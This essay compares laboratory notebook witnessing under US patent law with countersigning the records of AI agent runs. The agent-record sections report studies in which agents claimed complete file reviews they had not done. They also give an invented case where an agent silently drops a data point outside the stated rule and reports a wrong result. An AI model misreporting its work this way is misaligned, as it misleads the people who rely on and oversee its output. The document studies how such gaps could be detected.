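# Notebook witnesses and countersignatures: what a witness could attest about the work of AI agents

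## Background: notebook witnesses, agent records and the five things a countersigner can say

A notebook witness is a colleague who signs and dates a page of a researcher's laboratory notebook after the researcher has finished it. American laboratories collected these signatures for much of the twentieth century, usually under the words "read and understood", because United States patents went to whoever invented first and an inventor's own word was not enough to prove the date. AI systems now do some of the work that such notebooks describe, and the software around them stores an account of it, which a second party could also sign. The value of that signature would depend on what the signer means by it, which laboratories never quite settled even for paper notebooks.

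In the general sense, a witness is any party other than the author who vouches for something about a record or the work it describes. A countersignature is a second party's signature on a record that its author has already written or signed.

### The witnessed page

Idaho National Laboratory's *Proper Use and Maintenance of Laboratory Notebooks* (2024), a template for universities, describes the notebook as a bound, registered book with consecutively numbered pages. The researcher writes in indelible ink and in chronological order, signs and dates every page that holds data, corrects a mistake with a single line through it, and never removes a page. The researcher also draws a line or an X through any unused half page. Most of these rules make later changes easy to spot. Guidance from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2021) also requires the notebook to include all data from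 an experiment, including outliers, failed runs and any bad readings the researcher chooses to leave out of the analysis.

The second signature comes from a witness. Idaho National Laboratory asks a "knowledgeable peer" to sign only the pages that an invention disclosure may need. *Laboratory Record Keeping* (1997), a *Nature Biotechnology* article for scientists, recommends a witness's signature on every page, as soon as possible after the entry. The witness must understand the work but must not be a co-inventor, whose support would be self-serving.

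Guides differ widely on how soon after the work a witness should sign. Oregon State University's *Proper Maintenance of a Laboratory Notebook* recommends a signature every day and sets a limit of one week. Cal Poly Pomona's *The Inventor's Laboratory Notebook* allows a review every month or even every six months, after which the reviewer notes which pages he looked at and signs a line such as "Read and understood by", with name, title and date. A colleague who signs a January entry in June can vouch only for what the page looked like in June, so the reader must rely on the author's word for what it looked like in January.

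The wording also varies, and this matters more. The University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez's *Lab Notebooks and Record Keeping Procedures* has the witness to a page that sets down an idea write that he has read and understood it. If the page reports an experiment, the witness must have been in the room, and writes that he has "actually seen what is stated to have taken place". The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* (1999) had the witness sign "that you did the work recorded", in the form "Witnessed by Dr. Dale Doe". The institute's current guide, which has the same title, has the witness state "read and understood" instead. A colleague who had only read the notebook could sign the newer wording, but would find it hard to sign the older wording honestly without having seen some of the work.

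Some guidelines give one signature both meanings. The guidelines that the University of Houston posts for its notebook users provide a block headed "Disclosed to and Understood by", and treat a signature there as support for the claims that the events happened and that the signer understood the invention, though the printed words cover only the second claim. FindLaw's *Ignore U.S. Research Record Keeping Principles*, an article for patent owners, lists the verbs separately. A witness who is to corroborate an inventor (to supply evidence that does not rest on the inventor's word alone) must be able to testify that he "knew", "saw" or "read", and must have understood at the time what he saw or read.

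### An agent's run and who writes it down

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, predicts what comes next. By itself it only produces text. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, explain how it becomes an agent, a system that acts. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names an action and its details, for example a command to run on a computer. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. *SkVM* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which the agent receives a task, then reasons, issues a tool call and observes the result, repeating these steps until the task is done.

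The harness is the program that runs this cycle. It sits between the model and the machine where the work takes place; Claude Code and OpenCode are well-known examples. The model usually runs in its provider's data centre and never accesses files directly, so it receives all its information about the work through the harness. A run is one pass from the first instruction to the final answer. The agent record is the stored account of a run and consists of the messages, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the agent's final report.

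In the workflow that Gunsilius and colleagues take as typical, a researcher puts some datasets in a folder, states a question about the minimum wage and leaves the agent to answer it. The agent inspects the data, chooses which observations to drop, writes code, tries and revises preliminary analyses, and settles on one estimate. Much of this work does not appear in the finished script. When the three economists ran one agent thousands of times on random parts of a survey of fast-food restaurants, the agent did some analysis before saving any script in 97.9% of the runs. Another agent, working on the full survey, tried 26 specifications by its own count. Anyone who wants to know about such attempts has to consult the agent record.

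Normally, only the harness writes that record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found this to be true of all of them. The harness carries out the tool calls and also determines which of them are recorded. Similarly, a researcher with a paper notebook writes up his own work, which is why laboratories wanted a witness.

The resulting record can mislead even when everything in it is true. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the record in 19 of 28 runs of this harness with one company's model. They could detect this only because they had kept a separate log outside the harness. Most of the records they compared across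 all harnesses had no misleading gap, and nearly all that did came from SWE-agent. The case therefore shows that such gaps occur in ordinary use, but it is little evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

The final report can in turn differ from the record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the tool calls from the same run. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. These were all file reviews, and another AI model classified the reports, so the rate may not carry over to other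 work. But anyone who checked the record could have seen that the files were never read. A countersigner who reads only the report has less information than the agent had when it wrote it.

### Five statements

A countersigner, whether of a notebook page or of an agent record, can mean any of five things.

1. *The record existed.* It had this exact content by this date. A clerk who stamps a sealed envelope can state this with no idea what is inside.
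2. *I read it.* The signer went through the whole of what she signed. A visiting historian can read a page of organic synthesis from top to bottom and follow none of it.
3. *I understood it.* The signer could explain what the author did, or claims to have done, and how the result follows. A chemist can understand perfectly well a page on which the author invented every number.
4. *I saw the work happen.* The signer was there, or had some other direct view of the work as it went on. A colleague can watch an entire measurement and have no idea whether it would come out the same tomorrow.
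5. *I repeated the work.* The signer did it again and compared the results.

No statement on the list implies the next, and a later statement does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a person can repeat an experiment from a description over the telephone without having read the page, and can get the right answer from a page describing work that nobody did.

"Read and understood" combines the second and third statements. The date beside the signature adds a claim of the first kind, for which a digital record can use a hash or a digital signature. The Mayagüez wording for experiments is the fourth statement. None of the notebook guides includes the fifth in the witness's statement, though the National Cancer Institute's older guide called for entries clear enough that a colleague could duplicate the work using only the notebook and the articles cited in it.

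### An invented example: the 42 nM result

In this invented case, a laboratory has tested a compound on cells in a 96-well plate, a plastic tray of small wells that each hold cells and some dose of the compound. The laboratory wants to find the half-maximal concentration, the dose at which the compound has half its full effect. It has a written rule for excluding faulty wells. In the evening, a researcher gives an agent the raw readings and the rule, asks it to fit the dose-response curve, and goes home.

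In the morning there is an agent record. It lists three excluded wells, each with a reason that the rule allows, and a half-maximal concentration of 42 nM (nanomolar, billionths of a mole per litre). But the agent also excluded a fourth well, to which the rule did not apply, and the harness failed to save the tool call that removed it. That well lay near the middle of the curve, where a single reading can change the fit substantially. Applying the written rule to the raw readings gives 61 nM. Suppose too that nothing else in the record, such as a row count of 92 instead of 93, reveals the fourth exclusion.

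A countersigner needs only the file and a trustworthy clock to state that the record existed. An outside service could do this at seven in the morning without opening the file. The statement would be true even though the record contains the wrong number, because it would establish only that the record existed at that time.

A colleague has to go through the whole record, including the tool outputs, to state that she read it. She finds the same three exclusions in the list and the report, and 42 nM in both places. She has to do more to state that she understood it: know what the curve means, check each of the three wells against the rule, and see why the agent fitted the curve as it did. She can do all of this conscientiously and still miss the error, because the evidence for it is not in what she was given. If she has worked with the compound before, 42 nM may seem low to her. That would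 be a reason to go back to the raw readings, but she would then be starting to repeat the work.

Seeing the work happen is harder to define for an agent than for a person at a bench. A colleague who watched the harness's own display all night might have seen only what the harness was set to show. She would need to see the commands as they reached the computer, or the data table as it changed. She could then see the fourth well being removed, but she would have to notice it, perhaps among several hundred other commands. If she did, she could say that the record is wrong about the exclusions, but not yet that the answer should be 61.

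If she repeats the analysis from the raw readings and the written rule, she gets 61. That differs from the agent's 42, so she knows something is wrong, although she may need time to trace the difference to a missing well. If she instead runs the agent's saved script on the table the agent had cleaned, the fourth well is already missing and she gets 42 again. Neither approach tests whether someone filled the plate correctly the day before. She would have to run a new plate to test that.

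She could also give the whole task to the agent a second time. A model draws its words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to a different analysis. In the restaurant study, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on random subsamples of the data with the prompt unchanged. It chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the runs where that analysis looked at least as statistically favourable as it had at first, and in 7.2% of the others. Because the data also changed from run to run, these rates do not isolate the model's randomness. A second run that arrives at 61 nM would not show what the first one did, and one that arrives at 42 nM might have dropped the same well. A witness who writes "I repeated the work" therefore needs to say whether she repeated the script, the analysis from raw data, the agent's run or the experiment.

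Two of the five statements could have led a countersigner who looked in the right place to the error, the fourth through the missing exclusion and the fifth through the wrong number. The other three could all be true of a wrong record, and they take much less effort to make. By nine in the morning, a colleague, a second AI system and a time-stamping service could each have signed the 42 nM result. Which of the five statements can a countersigner of an agent's work truthfully make?

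## Witnessed notebooks under first-to-invent patent law, and after it ended

For United States patent applications filed before 16 March 2013, a person who filed second could still win the patent by proving that she had invented first. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, called this the essence of the old system in *Global Health Solutions LLC v. Selner* (2025). Under that system, the person who knew best when an idea was conceived also had the most to gain from claiming an earlier date.

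### Who was first

Patent law divides inventing into a mental step, conception, and a physical step, reduction to practice. Conception is the moment when the inventor has "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Courts have used these words for over a century, and the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) repeats them. A goal or a research plan is not enough for conception. According to *Establishing Priority of Invention in the USA*, a Wolters Kluwer guide for companies, an inventor can reduce an invention to practice by making it and testing it successfully for its purpose, or by filing a patent application, which the law treats as equivalent.

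Normally, whoever reduced the invention to practice first won. But under the statute, which the USPTO reproduces in its manual for examiners, someone who conceived first and finished second could still win if she had worked with reasonable diligence from before her rival's conception until her own reduction to practice.

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, independently invent the same valve. Ana has the complete idea on 10 January 2005 and tests a working valve on 20 September. Ben has the idea on 1 April and tests his valve on 1 June. Ben finishes first, so he wins unless Ana can show diligence from just before 1 April to 20 September. She loses if she dropped the project for all of July without a good reason, though it doesn't matter if she did nothing in February, before that period began. Wolters Kluwer accepts a late delivery of parts as a good reason and does not expect constant effort,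 but the inventor has to account for the entire period. FindLaw is stricter and warns that a single unexplained day at the critical time could lose the case.

Ana must also prove her dates. If a colleague signed her January page on 2 May, and she has no other evidence of when she wrote it, the page may prove only that she had the idea by 2 May, according to FindLaw. That is a month after Ben had his idea, so he would win however hard she worked.

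The patent office decided such contests in a proceeding called an interference. The party who had filed later, the junior party, usually had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it had invented first. Inventors could use the same kind of evidence against publications. If an article describing the valve had appeared in May 2005, an examiner could have rejected Ana's application over it. Ana could then have "sworn behind" the article by submitting a sworn statement and copies of her notebook pages. The USPTO required such a statement to show reduction to practice before the article's date, or conception before that date followed by diligence. She could do this only if the article had appeared less than a year before she filed.

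### Why the inventor needed someone else

Courts have given several reasons for not accepting an inventor's own word on these dates. One is to prevent fraud. *Record-Keeping and Proving Inventorship* (Burgy, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier ruling that gives this reason. Two others apply even if nobody lies. In *Selner*, the Federal Circuit repeated an older warning that even honest witnesses can convince themselves that they conceived a valuable invention. An opponent also has little evidence to rebut the inventor's testimony, since he was not in her laboratory and rarely has evidence of what she did there.

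Courts could accept evidence other than a witness's signature. Under a "rule of reason", they considered everything relevant and asked whether the inventor's story was credible. Burgy and colleagues list letters, grant applications, draft manuscripts and purchase orders as possible evidence. But a purchase order shows only that someone bought a part, so Wolters Kluwer ranks a signed and dated notebook entry highest, if someone capable of completely understanding the invention countersigned it.

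That requirement ruled out many people. FindLaw advises against using a secretary, because a witness to conception should be someone the inventor could have had a scientific discussion with about the idea. A witness to reduction to practice can understand less but must be able to testify to what work was done. The rule against co-inventors as witnesses was awkward, because the colleague who understood the work best was also the one most likely to suggest an improvement and become a co-inventor. FindLaw also advises against naming co-inventors too freely, since every extra name removes a potential witness.

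Firms made these practices part of office routine. Under Wolters Kluwer's model instructions, the company issues serially numbered notebooks and keeps an inventory of who has them. The witness signs and dates each page under the handwritten words "Read and Understood" or "Verified". Every quarter, the person in charge of the inventory checks that all new entries have both signatures. According to FindLaw, some companies did not let researchers leave for the day until their pages were signed and witnessed. Researchers also had reason to record days when they did no work, because an entry such as "waiting for sample analysis" or "out sick" could explain a gap in diligence years later, when nobody would remember the reason for it.

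The model instructions treat the witness's signature as attesting that the description is true, which a witness can't establish by reading alone. For important results, the guides also recommended repeating the work. Wolters Kluwer advises an inventor who made a breakthrough alone to repeat the test with a witness as soon as possible. FindLaw recommends that a different person repeat the process and record having done so, which is the fifth of the five statements. A repetition is strong evidence that the invention works but weaker evidence of when the inventor first made it work, because the repetition happens later.

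### What Gould's notary could vouch for

In November 1957, Gordon Gould, a graduate student in physics at Columbia University, filled nine notebook pages with a design for a device he called a laser. On 13 November he took them to a candy store in the Bronx whose owner was also a notary public. According to the Science History Institute's podcast episode *The Man, the Myth, the Laser*, the pages were so crowded that the owner could fit his stamp only in the margins. Gould did not apply for a patent then. He did not know that the idea was enough to get one, and he distrusted people he might have shown it to.

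Charles Townes, a professor two offices away, was working on the same problem. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) recounts that he entered his own first ideas in a notebook in September 1957 and then developed them with his brother-in-law, Arthur Schawlow. Townes and Schawlow filed on 30 July 1958, and Gould filed on 6 April 1959. Because he filed later, Gould was the junior party in the interference that followed, and he had to prove conception before 30 July 1958 and diligence from just before that day until he filed.

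He lost on both, and the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals' *Gould v. Schawlow* (1966) explains why in detail. The notary testified that he had not read the pages and would not have understood them if he had tried. He could say only that "those pages were full" when he signed, which is the first of the five statements. That was enough for the patent office's board to accept the notebook as genuine and substantially unchanged since the notary's visit, except for two small additions that Gould admitted having made afterwards.

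The judges found Gould's notebook too ambiguous to prove conception. The disputed claim described a tube with mirrors at the ends and with sides that let in the pumping light (the light that energises the material in the tube) and did not reflect stray laser light back. Gould had drawn the tube and the mirrors but had not specified the sides. He argued that any reader would see what they had to be like, and one of his expert witnesses agreed. Another was asked what the notebook showed about laser light and the side walls, and could not answer from its pages. The expert for Schawlow and Townes testified that an ordinarily skilled physicist could not have built a working laser from the notebook in 1957. All three testified in 1963, and the judges could not tell how much the experts were reading into the pages from what they had learned about lasers since.

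A physicist who had read the pages in November 1957 and discussed them with Gould could have testified to what they meant to a physicist at that time. The "read and understood" signature was meant to provide for such testimony, which a notary could not give. It might still not have been enough, because the physicist would also have been relying on memories six years old, and the court wanted a drawing that showed the whole conception unambiguously.

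To show diligence, Gould estimated that he had spent about a thousand hours on the laser between November 1957 and December 1958. His wife testified that he had worked on it continuously. She had a doctorate in biophysics but understood the laser work "only vaguely", and she could not link particular work to particular dates. Gould also had a second notebook of 87 pages. One person had signed page 23, dated 28 August 1958, and another had signed page 87, dated 1 December. Neither signer testified. The judges held that the notebook could in any case establish at most what Gould had done, not when. He had taken six and a half days off in July and two in August to write it, and depending on where those days fell, the gap between them could have been nearly two months. Two signatures three months apart could not rule out such a gap, as Gould's lawyer conceded.

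According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs and the ruby laser*, Gould eventually obtained a lucrative patent on an optically pumped laser amplifier, while Schawlow and Townes's basic claim survived.

### What changed on 16 March 2013

Congress ended the first-to-invent system with the America Invents Act of 2011. According to the USPTO's *Changes To Implement the First Inventor To File Provisions*, the new rules cover inventions with an effective filing date on or after 16 March 2013. The effective filing date is the day the inventor filed the application, or an earlier application's filing date that it is entitled to claim.

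If Ana and Ben were working ten years later, in 2015, and Ben filed on 15 June and Ana on 1 October, Ben would get the patent. Ana's January notebook page would not help her, even with a perfect witness signature, unless Ben took the idea from her. She would have no interference proceeding in which to present it, and she could not use it to swear behind an article that someone else published in May. Tridico and Bhattacharyya (2012) explain in *Don't Throw Away Lab Notebooks* that another person's earlier invention no longer matters unless that person disclosed it or filed an application.

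The old rules on priority of invention still apply to the claims of any application that contains, or ever contained, a claim with an effective filing date before 16 March 2013. Burgy and colleagues expect the old and new systems to coexist until March 2034, and perhaps until 2039 for patents whose term is extended. A notebook page from 2012 could therefore still decide a case, and the colleague who signed it may have to explain the signature more than twenty years later.

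Under the new law, notebooks help mainly with questions other than who invented first. An inventor has a one-year grace period in which her own publication does not count against her. If a collaborator publishes her idea during that year, she may have to show that he got it from her. A company that used an invention commercially for at least a year before someone else applied to patent it can defend itself against an infringement claim if it has clear evidence of that use. A patent must also still name the correct inventors. A deliberate error can invalidate it, and each named inventor has rights that she can assign, so disputes about inventorship are often about who owns the patent.

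### An email in place of a witness

The closest thing to the old contest is a derivation proceeding, in which a later applicant alleges that an earlier one took the invention from them. *Selner* was the first such case under the new law to reach the Federal Circuit. Marc Selner applied for a patent on a wound ointment on 4 August 2017. Four days later a company, Global Health Solutions, filed for the same method and named its founder, Bradley Burnam, as the inventor. The two men had worked on the ointment together. Each said he was the one who had realised that the petroleum jelly and the antiseptic would form a stable mixture if first heated separately, to different temperatures.

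Under the court's test, the second filer has to show that she conceived the invention and communicated it to the first filer before he filed. She does not have to prove diligent reduction to practice, although Tridico and Bhattacharyya had expected in 2012 that she would. The first filer can answer by proving that he had independently conceived the invention before her message arrived.

The patent office's board found that Selner had emailed the method to Burnam at 12:55 p.m. on 14 February 2014, and that Burnam had emailed it to Selner by 4:04 p.m. that day. The board focused on who was first. The judges called this an error, because under the new law that no longer matters. The error made no difference, since Selner could not have taken from Burnam an idea he already had.

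The company objected that Selner's emails were just more of his own word. The court disagreed, because nobody disputed that the emails were authentic and judges can read for themselves what a document shows. In any event, the mail server, not Selner, had generated the dates, times and addresses. The board also found support in messages from Burnam. His afternoon email was worded like Selner's, and two months later he told Selner's daughter that her father had "invented" what he called the "magic goo".

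No colleague had read, understood and signed anything. A computer had supplied the date, as the candy-store owner did for Gould, and had also recorded who received the message. Unlike in Gould's case, the judges found that Selner's email explained the method completely enough to show conception. It is hard to see what a reader's signature would have added to a document that clear.

A law clerk for Selner's lawyer had exported the emails from his account, and Global Health Solutions did not challenge them as forgeries. If a rival in another case made that challenge, the owner would need to show how the messages had been stored and who could have changed them. The judges did not decide whether a party must prove derivation by a preponderance of the evidence or by the higher standard that applied in interferences.

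Few laboratories will ever be in this position. Crouch (2025), in *Love Letters Gone Wrong*, reads the decision as keeping derivation a narrow and rare exception to the rule that the first filer wins. The USPTO warns its examiners that interferences and derivation proceedings are infrequent, costly and complex. Global Health Solutions filed its petition in August 2017 and lost its appeal eight years later.

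### Whether to keep the witness

The argument for giving up witness signatures is that their main purpose has gone, the disputes that remain are rare, and collecting a signature on every page takes two people's time. JD Supra's *Did Recent Changes in the Patent Laws Turn the Page* reports that some have begun to question the time and expense of notebooks altogether, and InsideCounsel's *The Notebook, end of a love story?* (2013) mentions a prediction that witnessing would become passé. Both articles, written by patent lawyers, reject the idea.

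InsideCounsel gives the most specific reasons for having notebooks witnessed. If two organisations collaborate and one files alone, the other must corroborate that it communicated the idea, and a witnessed notebook may help. Witness signatures might also authenticate a record when the inventor is no longer available. Tridico and Bhattacharyya want researchers to go on dating, signing and witnessing as strictly as before, and to record who attended each talk and what the inventor disclosed there. They concede that nobody needs corroboration just to apply for a patent. Both articles were predictions, since they appeared before the new rules took effect.

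Most of these arguments support keeping records more than they support having a colleague sign them. A colleague who signs Ana's page can help prove that she had the idea, but he cannot prove that Ben received it. An email or a meeting's attendance list is better evidence of that. A witness is still useful where the page is hard to interpret, or where the question is whether somebody did an experiment. JD Supra accepts a witness who attests either that he "read and understood" the page or that the work was done, but still calls for every page to be witnessed, ideally daily. Idaho National Laboratory's narrower rule, a witness only where an invention disclosure may need one, seems more proportionate to the risk.

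In the 1990s, FindLaw advised against relying on computer records alone, because people could alter them and nothing proved their date. By 2021, electronic notebooks were standard in many fields, according to Burgy and colleagues. A party who relies on one must show that it is authentic (what the party claims it to be) and reliable. A witness to a paper notebook signs in ink on the page he read, but the connection between an electronic signature and a page depends on who could log in under the witness's name and whether anyone could edit the page after he signed.

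The advice therefore covers the record-keeping system as well as the signature. JD Supra recommends a formal procedure for signing and witnessing, and safeguards against later changes, accidental or deliberate. Wolters Kluwer advises companies to limit and log access, prevent alterations, and preserve the records for the life of the patent. It also suggests that a non-inventor periodically review the records and tick a box to indicate that he has understood them or actually witnessed the tests. A company that adopts this should use one box for understanding the records and another for witnessing the tests. But the company normally runs the system that stores the ticks and the access log, so a suspicious rival would still be relying on the company's word for both.

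### Human conception and AI-assisted inventions

The USPTO's guidance of November 2025 provides the latest reason to document who thought of what. In February 2024 the office had told examiners to assess inventions made with AI by adapting a test for joint inventors, which asks how significantly each person contributed. It withdrew that approach because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. The office regards AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. A person who invents with their help must meet the ordinary standard of conception, which requires having had every element of the claimed invention in mind so clearly that building it would take only ordinary skill. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions of the guidance rely on the same court decisions, and that the new one only shifts the emphasis towards granting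 patents.

The law firm Morgan Lewis concludes in *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) that companies need to document the human contribution. The guidance itself supports this, because it says that an inventor who cannot describe her invention with particularity cannot later prove objectively that she had a complete mental picture of it. A dated notebook page is an obvious place for such a description. The USPTO does not ask for a witness, though, and it generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The evidence would probably matter only later, for example if a competitor tried to invalidate the patent by arguing that no human had conceived the invention.

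A witness could help in that dispute, but only if he signed early enough. Suppose a chemist draws a new drug molecule in her notebook on Monday and writes down why she thinks it will work. A colleague reads the page, understands it and signs it that evening. On Tuesday the chemist asks an agent to plan the synthesis. The colleague can later testify that she had the complete structure before the agent started. Suppose instead that the agent proposes the molecule on Tuesday and she copies it into her notebook on Wednesday. The colleague could honestly sign that page too, but his signature would not show whether the molecule came from her or from the agent.

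The witness cannot attest from the page where the idea came from. This matters because the USPTO allows inventors to use ideas that an AI system generates, but does not spell out when a person who adopts a model's complete proposal has conceived it herself. The agent record would be better evidence of this than either notebook page, since it should contain both her instructions and the agent's replies. But the record would have to be complete, and the harness that writes it usually belongs to the company that wants the patent or to one of its suppliers.

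## What courts held that "read and understood" proves

Companies had colleagues sign notebook pages so that the signatures could serve as evidence in a dispute. In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), two chemists swore that they had read and understood another chemist's notebook. The Federal Circuit accepted this as evidence that the pages existed, but not that anyone had done the experiments.

### The polymer notebook

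On 9 June 1986 Stephen Hahn, a chemist at Dow Chemical, and a co-inventor applied for a patent on a solid polymer whose chains can link to one another. Pui Wong, whose patent belonged to Shell, had filed for a patent on the same polymer on 23 December 1985. To win the interference that followed, Hahn had to prove that he had made the polymer before Wong's filing date and had known by then that it would work. He also had to submit enough evidence at the outset to win if Wong offered nothing in reply.

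Hahn submitted three affidavits. In his own, he stated that he had made the polymer before Wong's filing date, and he attached the notebook pages. The other two came from colleagues at Dow. William Harris, a senior research chemist, swore that he had read one of the pages and understood it. David Hughes, who led a project on polymer synthesis, swore the same about 75 pages in two notebooks. Hughes had signed the last page of each set.

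Hughes had signed under a printed certification, which a dissent in the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences' *Hahn et al. v. Wong* (1989) reproduces. The signer certified that he had read the entries, that he understood their subject matter, that no ruled space was left blank, and that the handwriting was Hahn's. All four claims are about the notebook rather than the work in the laboratory. Hughes's affidavit went no further, and neither he nor Harris stated that Hahn had performed the experiments, let alone when.

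The official who first reviewed this evidence found that the two men had shown only that the pages existed. Five of the board's seven members and the Federal Circuit agreed. The court wrote that the statements "established only that those pages existed on a certain date" and did not independently corroborate what Hahn had written on them.

Two qualified chemists did no more than the notary who stamped Gordon Gould's laser notebook to show that the author had done what the pages described. Hughes could follow Hahn's chemistry, whereas the notary could not have followed Gould's physics, and that difference matters if a court wants to know what a page means. But as far as the affidavits showed, Hughes knew about the experiments only from what Hahn had written.

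Hughes and Harris also failed to state in their affidavits when they had read the pages, and the copies that went to Wong had no dates on them. The block in the board's file was dated 10 October 1984, more than a year before Wong filed, but the majority refused to rely on it because "exhibits do not ordinarily speak for themselves". The dissenters thought it unreasonable to suppose that Hughes had signed on any other day, and they seem right on this point. But the date would not have helped Hahn, because the Federal Circuit treated his colleagues as having read the pages by a certain date and still found their statements insufficient.

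According to a 1959 ruling that the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences quoted, scientists take each other's reports on faith and correct them later if they have to, but a court has to guard against fabrication. The 1959 panel thought it better for a researcher to "share his laboratory with another", as some companies already required. The other person could then witness the work itself instead of only reading the notebook page.

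### What the graphs could not show

Hahn relied more on his graphs than on his colleagues. He had attached reduced photocopies of plots from five kinds of analysis. One was infrared spectroscopy, which records how much infrared light a substance absorbs at each wavelength. Chemists compare the resulting pattern to a fingerprint because it is so distinctive. Hahn argued that he could not have obtained these plots without making the polymer and analysing it. The board's dissenters agreed that it is virtually impossible to produce such a spectrum without the substance.

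However, a fingerprint identifies someone only if an examiner can match it to a known print. A judge looking at Hahn's plots would have needed to know that the peaks belonged to this polymer, that the sample in the instrument was the one Hahn described, and that the analysis took place before 23 December 1985. None of the three affidavits explained the plots. Some copies had machine-generated dates, others handwritten ones, and the rest had none. The judges held that interpreting the plots required facts independent of Hahn's own assertions, and that his colleagues had not supplied them.

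Hughes worked on polymers and presumably knew how to read an infrared spectrum, so he could probably have gone through the peaks and explained which substance they indicated. But he swore only that he had understood the pages, which told the court that he could explain them without explaining them.

Hahn pointed to *Berges v. Gottstein* (1980), in which a court accepted an inventor's notebooks and spectra. The Federal Circuit replied that the patent office had not questioned what the spectrum in *Berges* represented. The inventor in that case also had much more evidence than Hahn. He showed that he belonged to a highly organised research team, explained its routine for identifying and testing new compounds, and traced the independent testing of the compound in question.

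Judges have been more willing to look at raw data in other cases. In *Brown v. Barbacid* (2002), the patent office's board had disregarded a researcher's notebooks and autoradiographs (images made by radioactively labelled material) because it found them inadequately explained. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision and told the board to weigh this evidence as a person skilled in the field would. Unexplained graphs can therefore have some value as evidence, but a party with a specialist available takes an unnecessary risk by leaving judges to interpret them.

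Hahn never got a ruling on whether he had made the polymer first. His lawyers submitted more evidence after the initial review, but the board refused to consider it because not knowing the law on corroboration did not excuse their failure to submit it earlier. The case therefore decides only how much two "read and understood" affidavits and a set of unexplained plots prove. In Oblon's *A Critique of Recent Opinions of the Federal Circuit in Patent Interferences*, an interference lawyer says such a certification proves "not very much" where the issue is reduction to practice.

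### A thought and a deed

The same signature can be much stronger evidence when the issue is conception. In *Medichem, S.A. v. Rolabo, S.L.* (2006), the Federal Circuit cited an earlier ruling that *Hahn* had not destroyed the value of notebooks for corroborating conception, because the standard for corroborating a reduction to practice is more stringent.

The two standards differ for good reason, because conception is a thought and a sufficiently detailed page contains that thought. If Ana's notebook page of 10 January describes the whole valve, a competent colleague who reads it that evening has the complete idea in front of him and can tell whether anything is missing. Years later he can testify to what the page meant to an engineer at the time, which is the testimony Gould lacked.

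Reduction to practice is something an inventor does, and the notebook page only reports it. Suppose Ana writes on 20 September that the valve held its pressure for an hour. The page would look the same if she had made the test up. A colleague who understands the page knows what she claims to have done and what would follow if she did it, but not whether she did it.

A more detailed record does not close this gap. *An Abandoned Patent Application May Be Evidence of Conception* (2009) summarises a case in which a company tried to prove an earlier inventor's work with his abandoned patent application. A patent application is usually far more thorough than a notebook page, and the patent office records when it arrives. The court accepted the application as evidence that the inventor had conceived the invention, but not as corroboration that he had made it.

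A page can also fail to prove that an inventor had an idea if only the inventor can connect it to the right date. In the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Garmin International, Inc. v. Cuozzo Speed Technologies LLC* (2013), an inventor relied on a written disclosure with a witness's signature, but nobody established who the witness was. According to the law firm Finnegan, the board found the handwritten date unreliable by itself but said the signature "would serve as effective corroboration" if someone had authenticated it by testimony. Evidence that a business had kept the document as a routine record might also have helped.

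The same inventor produced his driving record because the police had cited him for speeding on the day he said he had the idea. The board said the record corroborated only that he had received a speeding ticket. The ticket was official, dated and independent of him, but it contained nothing about the invention.

*Corroborating Evidence of Conception Must Be Independent of Inventor Testimony* (Kim, Rodkey and Ferrill, 2018) describes a similar failure by a company called Apator, which offered an inventor's testimony, his emails and several drawings to show that he had conceived an invention before the filing date of a document cited against its patent. The court found the testimony insufficiently corroborated. In a dispute described in the National Law Review's *Microsoft Corp. v. SurfCast, Inc*, the patent office's board explained that a document adds nothing independent to the inventor's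 word if only the inventor can authenticate it. This objection did not apply to Marc Selner's emails about the wound ointment because his opponent did not dispute their authenticity.

### Three notebooks

An inventor's own notebook can sometimes help prove what the inventor did, as it did for Kenneth Berry, a chemist at DuPont. In 1955 Berry began growing fibres of sapphire, a crystalline form of aluminium oxide. A team at Union Carbide made similar crystals in 1957, and the two companies ended up in an interference. One disputed claim covered needle-like crystals between 3 and 50 microns wide. The patent office's board accepted that Berry had made sapphire fibres, since several colleagues had testified about them and X-ray analysis had identified them. But only Berry's own notes recorded the widths, so the board awarded the claim to Union Carbide.

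In *Berry v. Webb* (1969), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed that decision. The judges questioned what incentive Berry would have had to falsify the widths, since he could hardly have had in mind a later contest over crystals of exactly those sizes when he wrote them down. They also had testimony from his laboratory partner, Simmons, who had watched the experiments, understood the recorded results and signed the notebook as a witness. In their view, this established that the notebook had existed and that Berry had kept it properly at the time.

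Simmons usually signed some time after an experiment had ended. He once testified that an X-ray report was attached to a page when he signed it, although the report was dated later than his signature. The judges accepted his explanation, and a laboratory technician's testimony was consistent with his. The mistake did not ruin his evidence because he had seen the work himself and was not relying only on the page.

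Berry's notebook helped him prove only what he had written in it. A second claim covered flat crystals of a particular thickness. Berry had recorded the width of his flat crystals but not their thickness, and he argued that among hundreds of crystals of varying sizes, some must have had the required thickness. A Union Carbide researcher had testified that the company's flat crystals were three to five microns thick. Berry's argument did not convince the judges, and Union Carbide won that claim.

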